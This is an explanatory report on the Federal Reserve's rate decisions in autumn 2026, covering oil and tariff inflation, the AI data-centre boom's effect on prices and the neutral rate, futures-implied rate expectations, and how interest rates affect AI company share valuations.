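Pringle suggested that by raising rates at a steady pace, the Fed could also keep Iran from influencing US monetary policy through the oil price. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, had told Fortune that Iran seemed to be betting it could outlast the president, with the midterms approaching. But Warsh did not cite Iran's influence as a reason for the hold. It would also be a poor reason if higher oil prices were causing lasting inflation, because the Fed would have to respond to that inflation no matter who had caused it.

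Supporters of an increase could cite the Fed's own promises. Aubrey Woessner, an economist at the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, found the hold "a bit hard to square with its unconditional pledge to restore price stability". Woessner's colleague Laura Ullrich, who used to work at the Richmond Fed, said that "none of the inflation data has gotten better" since September and that inflation expectations had been creeping up, though they remained surprisingly stable. The economy also seemed strong enough to withstand an increase. Warsh said growth appeared to have picked up in the third quarter from 2.4% in the first half of the year, with consumer spending probably growing by more than 3% and business investment at about a double-digit rate.

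Inflation had also cancelled out the September increase, at least on one simple measure. Economists often subtract inflation from an interest rate to get the real rate, which shows what borrowing costs after allowing for rising prices. The middle of the Fed's range went from 3.625% to 3.875% in September, but yearly consumer price inflation went from 3.4% in August to 3.7%:

Before the increase: 3.625% − 3.4% ≈ 0.2%

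After the increase: 3.875% − 3.7% ≈ 0.2%

On this measure, the Fed was restraining the economy no more in October than in August. But borrowers repay loans in the future, so expected inflation is usually a better guide than past inflation. If people expected 2% inflation, the real rate was almost 1.9% and had risen by the full quarter point. The disagreement in October therefore depended a lot on expectations. If they were stable, the Fed could safely wait, but if they were rising, waiting would make borrowing cheaper in real terms and encourage more spending.

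Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the Fed not to respond to the rise in energy prices at all, Pringle reported. Byron Anderson, a bond investor at Laffer Tengler Investments, had similarly argued in June that the Fed could only wait for the shock to pass because "rate hikes don't solve oil prices today". The best evidence for this view is that petrol will add much less to yearly inflation from March 2027 if its price holds steady. Tariffs also raise prices only once, unless the government keeps increasing them. A rate rise in late 2026 could therefore do most of its damage after much of the inflation had gone.

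Bessent served a president who wanted lower rates, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Its main weakness is that inflation would have been above target even if petrol prices had not risen. The Fed had also missed its target for years before the war. If it ignored each new cause of inflation, inflation might never return to 2%.

Oil prices and employment fell in November, after the meeting, which favoured patience. But core inflation had remained high in October, and on 18 November the Fed governor Christopher Waller said that inflation was "headed in the wrong direction" and spreading. This mixed evidence makes a short delay easy to defend, but not a decision to ignore the shock completely.

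### Whether the election affected the October decision

The Fed held rates six days before elections in which the cost of living mattered to the president's party. Trump, who had appointed Warsh, opposed higher rates and was trying to fire Cook, although the Supreme Court ruled in June that she could keep her post while the case continued. Her situation might make other governors hesitate to vote for an increase.

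The minutes give some support to this suspicion. Nearly all the officials expected to raise rates by a quarter point in December, and some already wanted to do so in October. Given that expectation and worsening inflation, they needed a reason to wait until after the election. Their stated reason, that they wanted more information, would apply at almost any meeting.

But the September forecasts offer a simpler explanation. The median official expected one more increase by the end of the year, without specifying the meeting, and investors expected the Fed to act at every other meeting. An increase in September, a hold in October and an increase in December would fit both expectations. The Irish Times' *Fed holds US interest rates ahead of midterm elections* (2026) described the October hold as widely expected, and Irwin (2026), in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*, noted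 that officials had signalled they might well raise rates again by year-end.

The September increase is also hard to explain if officials were trying to help Trump. Every voting member supported it less than seven weeks before the election, when a hold would have been more useful to Republicans. In October, Kashkari and Logan voted to hold, although they had defied Warsh in July to demand higher rates. As regional bank presidents, they did not owe their jobs to Trump and had less reason than the governors to fear him.

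There is no direct evidence that the election influenced any official's vote on rates. It could still have tipped a close decision, since officials may have wanted to avoid seeming to interfere in the campaign, and they would be unlikely to admit it. But a second increase was already likely by the end of the year, so politics could plausibly have delayed it by six weeks at most.

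## Is the AI boom itself pushing interest rates up?

The AI boom was probably pushing US interest rates up in the autumn of 2026, though its effect on inflation looks smaller than the war's and is harder to measure. Building data centres immediately raises demand for workers, electricity, chips and borrowed money, while most of the savings from using AI come later. AI companies' own spending therefore caused some of the pressure that high rates put on them.

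### How data centres raise prices

A company that builds a data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers, power and large numbers of chips. When these are scarce, it has to outbid other buyers. In February, Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had complained that they couldn't hire heating and cooling technicians "because data centers are absorbing all the people", according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026). Other local firms then have to pay more for technicians or wait for them.

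Memory chips are the clearest case, because phones and laptops compete with AI servers for them. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that US smartphone prices rose in October at their fastest pace on record.

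By November several senior Fed officials were partly blaming AI for inflation. Goolsbee called inflation "disturbingly high" and said data-centre construction was contributing to it (CBS News, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*, 2026). The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said AI investment was adding to demand and inflation (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

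### Lisa Cook's warning

Lisa Cook, one of the two officials who voted for another increase in October, had warned about AI's effect on inflation at Oakland Tech Week on 28 September (*Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy*, 2026). *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI appeared to be "postponing inflation's return to our 2% target". She expected AI to lower inflation modestly within a few years, but too late to offset the pressure building in 2026.

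Cook did not want the Fed to respond to every price that AI pushes up. Chips, computers and software had become more expensive partly because spending had shifted towards them, and she expected these price pressures to ease as producers caught up. Raising everyone's borrowing costs to make chips cheaper could be a mistake, she said, because "our tools are too blunt to target narrow sectors". She was more concerned about electricity and construction labour, which all kinds of businesses need.

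According to Yang Chen's Chinese-language report *AI turns from a reason to cut rates into an argument for raising them*, Cook said in her speech that electricity and water had become about 5% more expensive over the past year. She said companies had committed $2 trillion to AI projects but had spent only a small part of it, so most of the demand was still to come. She also said rising AI shares had made households richer, which encouraged them to spend more.

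The $2 trillion equals about 6% of a year's US output, but companies will spread it over several years and may cancel some of it. A large part will pay for chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, which raises chip prices worldwide but doesn't take electricians away from American builders.

Three days after the speech, Cook called AI's effect on inflation one of her main concerns for 2027 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*). She also questioned whether the Fed should keep looking through supply shocks, now that they were more frequent and their effects had lasted surprisingly long. She had been more hopeful in August, when her *Outlook for the US and Alaskan economies* listed AI's demand for chips alongside tariffs and oil as pressures that might fade.

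### The neutral rate

AI could also push interest rates up without raising any particular price, by raising the neutral rate, which is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The neutral rate depends on how much people want to save and how much companies want to invest. When companies want to borrow a lot more for data centres, interest rates must rise to persuade savers to lend more or other borrowers to borrow less.

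Suppose the neutral rate is 3%. A federal funds rate of 3.875%, the middle of the Fed's range, is 0.875 percentage points above neutral and slows the economy. If AI investment lifts the neutral rate to 3.5%, the same federal funds rate is only 0.375 points above it. To restrain the economy as much as before, the Fed would have to raise its rate to 4.375%, or two of its usual quarter-point increases.

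Nobody can observe the neutral rate directly, so officials infer it from how the economy behaves. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed said in February that AI investment might be pushing it up, according to Yardeni Research (2026). Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor as chairman, said in March that AI probably raises the neutral rate in the near term, according to Fortune (2026). Cook also raised the possibility in a February speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), but added that the neutral rate could fall later. It might fall if, for example, most of the income from AI went to wealthy people who save much of what they earn.

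### How Warsh's view of AI changed

AI could instead lower inflation by making workers more productive. If pay rises 4% and each worker produces 3% more per hour, the labour cost of each product rises only about 1%. Companies can then raise pay without raising prices much.

Warsh made this case before he became chairman. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in November 2025, he wrote that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force", meaning it would reduce inflation. According to the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, he also argued that interest rates should fall before the productivity gains arrived.

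Other economists objected to setting policy based on gains that hadn't happened yet. Fed governor Michael Barr said in February that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", according to Charles Schwab's *Fed Watch*. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, warned that treating AI as certain to lower inflation could lead the Fed to cut rates too early.

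Warsh became more cautious after he took over in May. In July he avoided senators' questions about AI's effect on inflation (ABC News, *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump*, 2026). At Jackson Hole in August, he asked in *In Our Time* (2026) whether AI would cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, "and if so, when?" He also set up a task force to study AI's implications for the Fed. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Microsoft executive and an economist working with Anthropic, all of whom have ties to the industry.

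By 16 October Warsh was close to Cook's position on the near term. Speaking in Bangkok, he called the rise in AI spending a "shock" that was "hitting the demand side of the economy" first, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). He still expected AI to make the country richer eventually. A month later, at a conference in San Francisco, he said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average and didn't mention inflation.

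So Warsh still held his long-run view but had changed his mind about what the Fed should do in the meantime. In 2025 he wanted rates to fall ahead of the productivity gains, but in September 2026 he voted to raise them. By then inflation was higher and data-centre spending had grown. His circumstances had also changed, since he wrote the article while Trump was choosing a new chairman. Roubini noted in *Kevin Warsh Is in for a Rude Awakening* that the president wanted one who would push for lower rates.

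Cook and Warsh therefore disagreed less than their reputations suggest. A data centre uses labour and materials for months before it serves customers, who then need time to change how they work. Cook expected the benefits within a few years, and Kashkari thought AI could raise productivity over five to ten years. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called Warsh's argument fundamentally a long-run bet, made when AI was clearly adding to inflation.

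### Why lower inflation may not mean lower rates

Even if Warsh is right about inflation, interest rates might not fall. Jefferson said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could make companies want to invest more, and that their demand for funding would raise interest rates. Roubini made a similar argument before Warsh took office.

The late 1990s are a useful comparison. Computers and the internet were raising productivity, and Fed chairman Alan Greenspan put off rate increases because he thought the economy could grow quickly without much inflation. Inflation stayed fairly low, but the federal funds rate was above 5% for most of the period and reached 6.5% in 2000, because companies and households were eager to borrow and spend.

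Investors therefore need separate evidence for two claims about AI. AI might bring inflation back to 2%, which would let the Fed reverse any rate increases it had made to fight inflation. It might also leave the neutral rate higher than before the boom, which would keep borrowing more expensive than it was in the 2010s.

### How large the effect is

The growth figures fit the view that AI was adding to demand. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), which linked the upward revision to AI-related business investment as well as consumer spending. In March, Fed officials had put the economy's long-run growth rate at 2%. Core inflation was still high in October. Inflation should have been easing if growth was rapid because AI had already increased what the economy could produce.

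There was also little sign of a new productivity boom. Output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. If AI were already making the whole economy much more efficient, productivity growth should have risen as more companies used it. AI may still have kept growth from slowing, but the overall figure can't show whether it did.

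Productivity growth was still helping to contain inflation. Hourly pay rose 3.1% in the year to August, but labour costs per unit of output rose by only about 1%. Warsh's mechanism was therefore working, but slow pay growth also held down labour costs, and AI's contribution is unknown.

The direct effect on consumer prices is probably modest. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the CPI basket, and phones and computers together make up less than 1%. Using Cook's figure for electricity and assuming that phones and computers both rose by IDC's 29% gives:

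Electricity: 0.025 × 5% ≈ 0.1 percentage point

Phones and computers: less than 0.01 × 29% ≈ less than 0.3 percentage points

Together they would add less than about 0.4 points to yearly inflation, compared with about one point from petrol. This estimate is probably too high, because electricity prices were also rising for reasons unrelated to data centres, and the average phone price goes up when manufacturers stop selling cheap models, even if no model costs more. But it also leaves out builders' pay, software and the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up. Software has a larger weight in the Commerce Department's index, which the Fed targets, so AI's effect on that measure may be larger.

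The Fed's growth forecasts offer a very rough guide to AI's effect on the neutral rate. In March officials raised their estimate of long-run growth from 1.8% to 2%, and economists often assume that the neutral rate rises about as much as long-run growth does. If AI accounted for the whole revision, it would have raised the neutral rate by about 0.2 percentage points, slightly less than one ordinary Fed increase. The construction boom's temporary effect on interest rates could be larger, because companies were trying to raise so much money at once.

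### What a fall in AI spending would do to rates

If AI spending holds interest rates up, a cut in that spending should bring them down. Companies would borrow less, memory chips would become cheaper, and households whose shares had lost value would spend less. The Fed would then have less reason to raise rates. Warsh described a severe version of this in San Francisco, on a day when AI shares were falling again. He said disappointing returns on AI investment could bring down share prices and lead to an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment.

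Lower rates would cushion AI companies only in part, because lower spending would also reduce their sales. Suppose investors cut their forecast of a chipmaker's profits by 20%, and lower interest rates make each dollar of those profits worth 5% more. The company is still worth 16% less than before:

0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84

A housebuilder would benefit from lower rates and has no chip orders to lose. Falling AI investment could therefore help some other shares while AI shares continued to drop, unless the slowdown became bad enough to hurt everyone.

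Any relief on interest rates may also arrive late. Share prices can fall in a day, but suppliers still have orders to fill, and builders don't abandon half-finished data centres after one bad week in the stock market. Meanwhile, petrol prices and tariffs would keep inflation up. The ten-year Treasury yield fell on 5 November but was back above 5% two weeks later, even though the S&P 500 had fallen further. A worse inflation report came out between those dates, and any relief from weaker AI shares was too small or too slow to keep long-term rates down.

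## What further rate increases did investors expect?

By early December 2026, investors were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by another quarter point on 9 December. In mid-November they had also expected about two more increases by September 2027. Expected rates fell on the worst days of the crash but rose sharply between its two slides.

### How to read expected rates from futures prices

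Traders can bet on the federal funds rate by buying and selling futures contracts, one for each month. A contract settles at 100 minus the average federal funds rate for its month, so if the rate averages 4%, it settles at 96. Its price before settlement shows roughly what rate traders expect.

In an illustrative example, the federal funds rate is 3.88%, the Fed is about to meet, and the contract for the month after the meeting trades at 96.02.

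Expected rate: 100 − 96.02 = 3.98%

Expected increase: 3.98 − 3.88 = 0.10 percentage points

Chance of a 25-basis-point increase: 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 40%

The best-known tool of this kind is FedWatch, from the exchange company CME Group. It calculates its odds from these futures, according to EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026).

The 40% is correct only if the Fed will either raise its rate by a quarter point or leave it alone. The same price would fit a 20% chance of a half-point increase and an 80% chance of no change, or a 50% chance of a quarter-point increase, a 40% chance of no change and a 10% chance of a quarter-point cut.

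The price also includes a risk premium, because borrowers who would suffer from higher rates may accept a slightly worse price for protection. If that premium made up 0.02 points of the 3.98%, the true chance of an increase would be 32%. The premium is usually larger for contracts further ahead, so futures are a better guide to the next meeting than to later ones.

The yield on two-year Treasury bonds is another guide to the interest rates investors expect. An investor can lend to the government for two years or lend overnight repeatedly, so the two-year yield should be close to the average federal funds rate expected over that period, plus a premium. The ten-year yield is a weaker guide to the Fed's next few meetings, because it also depends on expected inflation, growth and government borrowing many years ahead.

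### Before and after the September increase

The two-year yield averaged 4.22% in August and 4.65% in September, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 2-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. That 0.43-point rise was larger than the Fed's 0.25-point increase on 16 September, so investors must have come to expect further increases or demanded a larger premium. They had reason to expect further increases because Warsh had taken a harder line at Jackson Hole in late August, and the median Fed official forecast a second increase before the end of the year.

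The two-year yield rose again in October, to an average of 4.74%, as oil became more expensive. The ten-year yield went above 5.30% at one point that month, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). AI shares had already begun to fall, so high rates did coincide with falling share prices in October.

When the Fed held rates on 28 October, traders bet that the next increase would come in December, Gioino reported. Three days later, futures prices implied a 70.7% chance of a December increase, slightly lower than on the day after the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026). An increase in December would fit the common view that the Fed would raise rates at every other meeting.

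Prices for later meetings implied a slower pace. The Fed had seven meetings left through September 2027, so raising rates at every other one, starting in December, would mean four increases, or 100 basis points. In early November investors had priced in only about 40 basis points. That figure is an average over all the possibilities, including an early stop or a return to cuts, so some investors may have expected four increases and others none.

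### Whether expected rates rose or fell as stocks fell

On 5 November, the worst day of the first slide, the two-year yield fell by 12 basis points to 4.46%, and the ten-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. The two-year figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026), which doesn't date the reading but gives a ten-year yield that matches that day's. Associated Press suggested that investors were buying government bonds for safety.

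The odds of a December increase were 72.8% on 6 November, before that morning's jobs report, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Put December Fed Increase Odds at 72.8% Before Jobs Report* (2026). That was only two points higher than on 31 October, so the fall in the two-year yield probably came from lower expectations for interest rates in 2027 or from demand for safe bonds, which lowers yields even if expectations about the Fed stay the same.

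The same futures prices implied a 63.4% chance of exactly one increase by the end of the January meeting, a 15.1% chance of two, and a 21.6% chance of no change.

Yields turned slightly upwards the next day, after the first official estimate showed that US employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, more than economists expected, as dpa-AFX's *Treasuries Give Back Ground Following Stronger-Than-Expected Jobs Data* (2026) reported. The following week, the two-year yield jumped 17 basis points in one session to 4.73%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Jumps 17 Basis Points to 4.73%*, and then another 13 to 4.86%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Jumps to 4.86%, Signaling a Prolonged Fed Hold* (2026).

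These readings appear to be for 10 and 12 November, as the bond market was closed on the 11th for Veterans Day. The timing of the first jump fits October's consumer price report, which showed a monthly rise of 0.4%, compared with the 0.3% economists had forecast. The cause of the second jump is less clear.

Expected rates had just risen steeply when the second slide began on 12 November, the first day of the Nasdaq Composite's seven-day losing streak. They then fell as the slide got worse. The two-year yield was down to 4.79% by 18 November, and on 20 November, the last day of the slide, it apparently dropped by 13 basis points to 4.63% (24/7 Wall St., *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 13 Basis Points to 4.63%*, 2026). Higher rates may therefore have helped to start the second slide, but they were not rising on its worst day.

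After that, yields and AI shares recovered together for a while. The two-year yield was back at 4.84% by about 1 December, after rising 10 basis points in a day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Hits 4.84%, Signaling Markets Have Dropped Rate-Cut Bets* (2026). Oil prices may have contributed, because Brent jumped that day after Trump's remarks on Iran.

| Date | Latest news | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield |
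|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Midterm results | 4.58% | 4.90% |
| 5 November | First crash in AI shares | 4.46% | 4.84% |
| 18 November, early | October inflation figures | 4.79% | 5.09% |
| 19 November, early | October Fed minutes | 4.80% | 5.06% |
| 20 November | Low point of the second slide | 4.63% | 4.93% |
| 1 December | Trump's remarks on Iran | 4.84% | 5.06% |
| 4 December, early | November jobs report | 4.83% | 5.05% |

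Differences of a few basis points in the table mean little. The official yields use price quotes from about 3:30 p.m., according to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), while news reports give the yield at the time of writing.

### From the October inflation figures to the October minutes

By 18 November, traders no longer doubted that the Fed would raise rates in December. Futures prices implied a 98% chance of a quarter-point increase and a 2% chance of a half-point one, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Mixed Ahead of Fed Minutes, Speeches* (2026). The FedWatch figures were 95.4% and 4.6%.

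Neither set of odds leaves any room for a hold, but this comes from the method. Once the price implies an increase of more than 25 basis points, the calculation assumes that the Fed will choose between a quarter point and a half point. The FedWatch odds amount to an expected increase of about 26 basis points:

0.954 × 25 + 0.046 × 50 ≈ 26.2

A small chance of a hold combined with a slightly larger chance of a half-point increase would produce the same price. Prediction markets avoid this problem because people bet directly on each outcome. Polymarket traders put the chance of an increase at 95% in late November, up from the mid-70s earlier in the month, according to EconoTimes' *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied Probability* (2026).

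Expectations for 2027 had also risen in the two weeks after the midterms, even though the stock market had crashed in that time. Amanda Sundstrom, a strategist at the Swedish bank SEB, said the market was pricing in nearly 80 basis points of increases by September 2027, almost 40 more than two weeks earlier. Sundstrom attributed this to a resilient economy and high inflation.

Some of this was probably a risk premium. If the federal funds rate rose steadily by 80 basis points until September 2027 and then stayed there, it would average about 4.5% over two years, but the two-year yield was almost 4.8%. Investors either expected more increases after September 2027 or wanted a higher yield for the risk of them.

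Warsh's mid-November remarks in San Francisco, which did not mention inflation, seem to have had little effect on these expectations. In October he had said, "I don't prejudge meetings". Traders learned more from the minutes of the October meeting, released on the afternoon of 18 November. Some officials were leaning towards a half-point increase in December, according to Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall in Asian Trade, Shrug off Fed Rate Hike Prospect* (2026). The odds of such an increase rose from 2% to 8%.

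That change raised the expected December increase by only 1.5 basis points. The ten-year yield fell slightly the next morning, and the two-year yield was almost unchanged. Investors had already taken into account the inflation figures that worried the officials.

### The November jobs report

The last major surprise before the December meeting was the November jobs report, published on Friday 4 December. US employment fell by 6,000, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department also lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000 jobs, and pay grew less than expected, according to MarketPulse's *US payrolls fall by 6,000 in November*.

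Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall when some of them stop looking. The share of adults working or looking for work slipped in November, which makes the lower rate less reassuring.

Other details made the jobs report look less alarming. Government employers cut 12,000 jobs while private employers added 6,000, according to InfoQuest's Thai-language report *Bond yields fall after US hiring slumps in November* (2026), so the government accounted for the whole decline. Two days earlier, the payroll company ADP had estimated that private employers added 76,000 jobs, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Hiring had clearly slowed, but the official monthly figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so one report can't show that employment was shrinking.

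On the news, the two-year yield fell 5 basis points to 4.83% and the ten-year yield fell 4 to 5.05%, according to Fang's Chinese-language report *US employment unexpectedly falls by 6,000 in November* (2026). The ten-year yield later fell to about 5.02%, possibly helped by a University of Michigan survey. Consumers in the survey expected inflation of 3.5% over the next 12 months, down from 3.7% a month earlier, Associated Press reported.

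AI shares, including Nvidia and other chipmakers, fell sharply that day even though expected interest rates were lower. Shares in several housebuilders rose because cheaper mortgages would help them sell homes.

The report changed traders' expectations for 2027 more than their expectations for December. Traders reduced their bets on further increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026). But the two-year yield was still higher than on any day of the first slide, so they had given up only a small part of the increases they had priced in since early November.

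### How far economists expected the Fed to go

Economists mostly agreed about December but disagreed about what would follow. In September, Robin Brooks forecast that the Fed would reverse its three cuts of 2025, which would mean one more increase after December, to a range of 4.25% to 4.5%. In mid-November, investors expected rates to rise above that range.

Elisabet Kopelman, who follows the Fed for SEB, expected it to stop raising rates sooner. After the October minutes, she still forecast a single increase, in December, but saw a clear risk of another, possibly in March, because economic data since the October meeting had been strong. Kopelman's forecast is compatible with the 80 basis points that Sundstrom saw in market prices, because a forecaster gives the outcome she considers most likely, while market prices also reflect less likely outcomes in which inflation gets out of control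 and the Fed has to raise rates much more.

Stuart Paul, an economist at the Swiss bank UBS, said the minutes showed Fed officials were increasingly concerned that price pressure was broadening while the economy grew strongly. If he was right, cheaper petrol alone would not be enough to make the Fed stop raising rates.

The jobs report strengthened the argument for stopping after December. MarketPulse concluded that the case for rapid increases in 2027 had weakened. However, Lindsay Rosner of Goldman Sachs Asset Management said the labour market as a whole was still strong, though she called the figures slightly disappointing.

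Both readings were reasonable because the Fed was getting conflicting signals. Core inflation on the measure it targets was 3.3% in October, above the 3.2% economists had expected, which would normally be a reason to raise rates. But a real drop in employment would be a reason to wait. The next two or three jobs reports could show whether the drop was real, but they would come after the December decision.

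### Market pricing before the December meeting

On the morning of 4 December, after the jobs report, futures prices implied a 94.6% chance of a quarter-point increase and a 5.4% chance of a half-point increase, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026). The day before, the figures had been 92.5% and 7.5%. The chance of a quarter-point increase rose after the bad news about jobs only because traders thought a half-point increase was less likely. The expected increase fell from 26.9 to 26.4 basis points.

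Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, also expected a quarter-point increase, which would take the Federal Reserve's target range to 4% to 4.25%. They gave it a 95% chance, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026).

The increase was so widely expected that bond and share prices should already have reflected it by 6 December. Leaving rates unchanged would have been a surprise. Otherwise, investors stood to learn most from the officials' new forecasts for 2027, which Kopelman thought would probably signal another increase.

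## How do higher interest rates and dearer oil reduce the value of AI companies?

Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today, which reduces the value of fast-growing AI companies most. They also make data centres more expensive to finance, which hurts neoclouds such as CoreWeave most. Expensive oil hurts AI companies mainly by raising inflation and interest rates, and by making investors less willing to take risks. It adds little to the cost of running a data centre.

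### What the discount rate does to a share price

A share is a claim on money that a company will pay out in the future. Investors mark that money down because they have to wait for it and might never get it. The discount rate is the annual rate at which they mark it down. At a discount rate of 9%, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $42.24. If the rate rises to 9.5%, the money due in one year loses 0.5% of its value and the money due in ten years loses 4.5%.

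Investors can value a share by marking down every future payout and adding up the results. If the payouts grow at a steady rate forever, the sum comes to:

Price = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose two companies will each pay out $1 per share next year. Investors expect payouts to grow by 6% a year at one company and by 2% at the other.

| Expected growth | Price at a 9% discount rate | Price at 9.5% | Change |
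|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 1 ÷ 0.03 = $33.3 | 1 ÷ 0.035 = $28.6 | −14% |
| 2% a year | 1 ÷ 0.07 = $14.3 | 1 ÷ 0.075 = $13.3 | −7% |

The fast-growing company loses twice as much because its payouts lie further in the future. At a 9% discount rate, payouts more than ten years away account for about 76% of its price, compared with 51% for the slow-growing company.

Small changes in the discount rate can cause large falls in price. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, and the fast-growing company would fall that much if its discount rate rose by only about 0.17 percentage points:

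1 ÷ (0.0917 − 0.06) ≈ $31.5

The slow-growing company would need a rise of about 0.41 points. If investors instead cut their growth forecast for the first company from 6% to 5.83%, its price also falls by about 5.5%, with no change in interest rates. A fall in a share price alone therefore doesn't show whether interest rates or expected growth has changed.

The discount rate is the return investors could get without risk, usually from government bonds, plus a risk premium, according to *Does the Equity Term Structure Respond to Monetary Policy Shocks?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed research blog Liberty Street Economics. Treasury yields fell on 5 November, so if the discount rate for AI shares rose that day, the risk premium must have risen by more than yields fell.

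### Why it matters how long high rates last

The example exaggerates how much the Fed can affect share prices because it assumes the discount rate rises permanently. Investors might expect the Fed to reverse its increases once the oil shock has passed. If the extra half-point lasts only two years, each company loses less than 1% of its value.

| How long the discount rate stays at 9.5% | Company growing 6% a year | Company growing 2% a year |
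|---|---|---|
| Two years | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| Ten years | −4.0% | −3.4% |
| Forever | −14% | −7% |

The war's effect on AI shares therefore depends a lot on how long investors expect high inflation to last. If they expect rates to fall after two years, discounting lowers share values very little, and it gives fast-growing companies no particular reason to fall more than others. If they expect the war, tariffs and data-centre construction to keep rates high for a decade or more, the loss is several times larger. Ten-year Treasury yields of about 5% in the autumn suggest that investors did not expect a quick return to low rates, although part of that yield paid them for the risk of being wrong.

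The formula also leaves out why rates rise. If rates rise because the economy is growing faster, companies may sell more, and the higher growth rate can cancel out the higher discount rate. If they rise because of inflation, companies that can raise their prices will eventually pay out more dollars. An oil supply shock is bad for shareholders because it can raise interest rates while slowing sales.

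No company can grow by 6% a year forever, because it would eventually become larger than the economy. AI companies usually grow much faster than that for some years and then slow down, and some pay their shareholders nothing yet. The formula is useful for comparing the effects of different changes, but it can't give the right price for Nvidia.

### How shares have reacted to the Fed in the past

Economists can test how interest rates affect shares by looking at days when the Fed surprised investors. The classic estimate comes from *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* (Bernanke and Kuttner, 2004), which covers 131 days between 1989 and 2002 when the Fed met or changed its rate. Bernanke and Kuttner used futures prices to separate the surprise in each decision from what investors had expected, then compared each surprise with that day's change in US share prices.

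A surprise cut of 25 basis points raised share prices by about 1% on average, equivalent to 4.68% for a full percentage point. The expected part of each decision had little or no effect, because investors had already allowed for it.

Six unusual days account for much of the result. On one of them, in August 1991, shares jumped because a coup in Moscow had collapsed. Without those six days, the estimate drops to 2.55% per point.

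Bernanke and Kuttner also found that shares reacted more strongly when a surprise changed the rates investors expected in the following months. When the rate expected three months later moved as much as the current rate, shares moved by about 6.2% for each percentage point of surprise. When the Fed only acted earlier or later than expected, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that a delay from October to December should hardly have affected AI shares, while higher expected rates for 2027 could have done more harm.

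Newer estimates are similar. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2026), in *The Effect of the Federal Reserve on the Stock Market*, measured share prices from 10 minutes before Fed announcements to 20 minutes after them, which leaves less time for other news to affect prices. In data up to 2023, a surprise increase of one point in the current rate lowered share prices by about 3.3%. A surprise increase of one point in the rates investors expected over the next year lowered them by 4.8%. The effect is larger in *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), where a policy change that cuts the one-year Treasury yield by about 0.2 points lifts the S&P 500 by about 1.9%, or more than 9% per point.

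A loss of 4% to 5% roughly matches the pricing formula's result for the fast-growing company when its discount rate rises by one percentage point for five or six years. A permanent rise of the same size would reduce the company's value by 25%. So investors don't seem to have treated most of the Fed's surprises as permanent.

But Fed surprises are usually tiny. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen put the average at 2 to 4 basis points, which would typically move the market by less than 0.2%. Most changes in expected rates happen between meetings, when investors react to inflation reports, jobs figures and speeches. These studies can show how sensitive shares are to a Fed surprise on its own, but they miss most of the ways interest rates affect the stock market.

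Researchers also disagree about why shares fall when the Fed surprises investors with higher rates. Bernanke and Kuttner found that changes in expected real interest rates explained very little, and that most of the effect came from the extra return investors wanted for holding shares. Nagel and Xu (2024), in *Movements in Yields, not the Equity Premium*, used a different method and attributed most of it to changes in government bond yields. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's estimates were in between, attributing about a third of the effect to yields when they used surprises in the current rate and about three-quarters when they used surprises in the rates expected over the next year.

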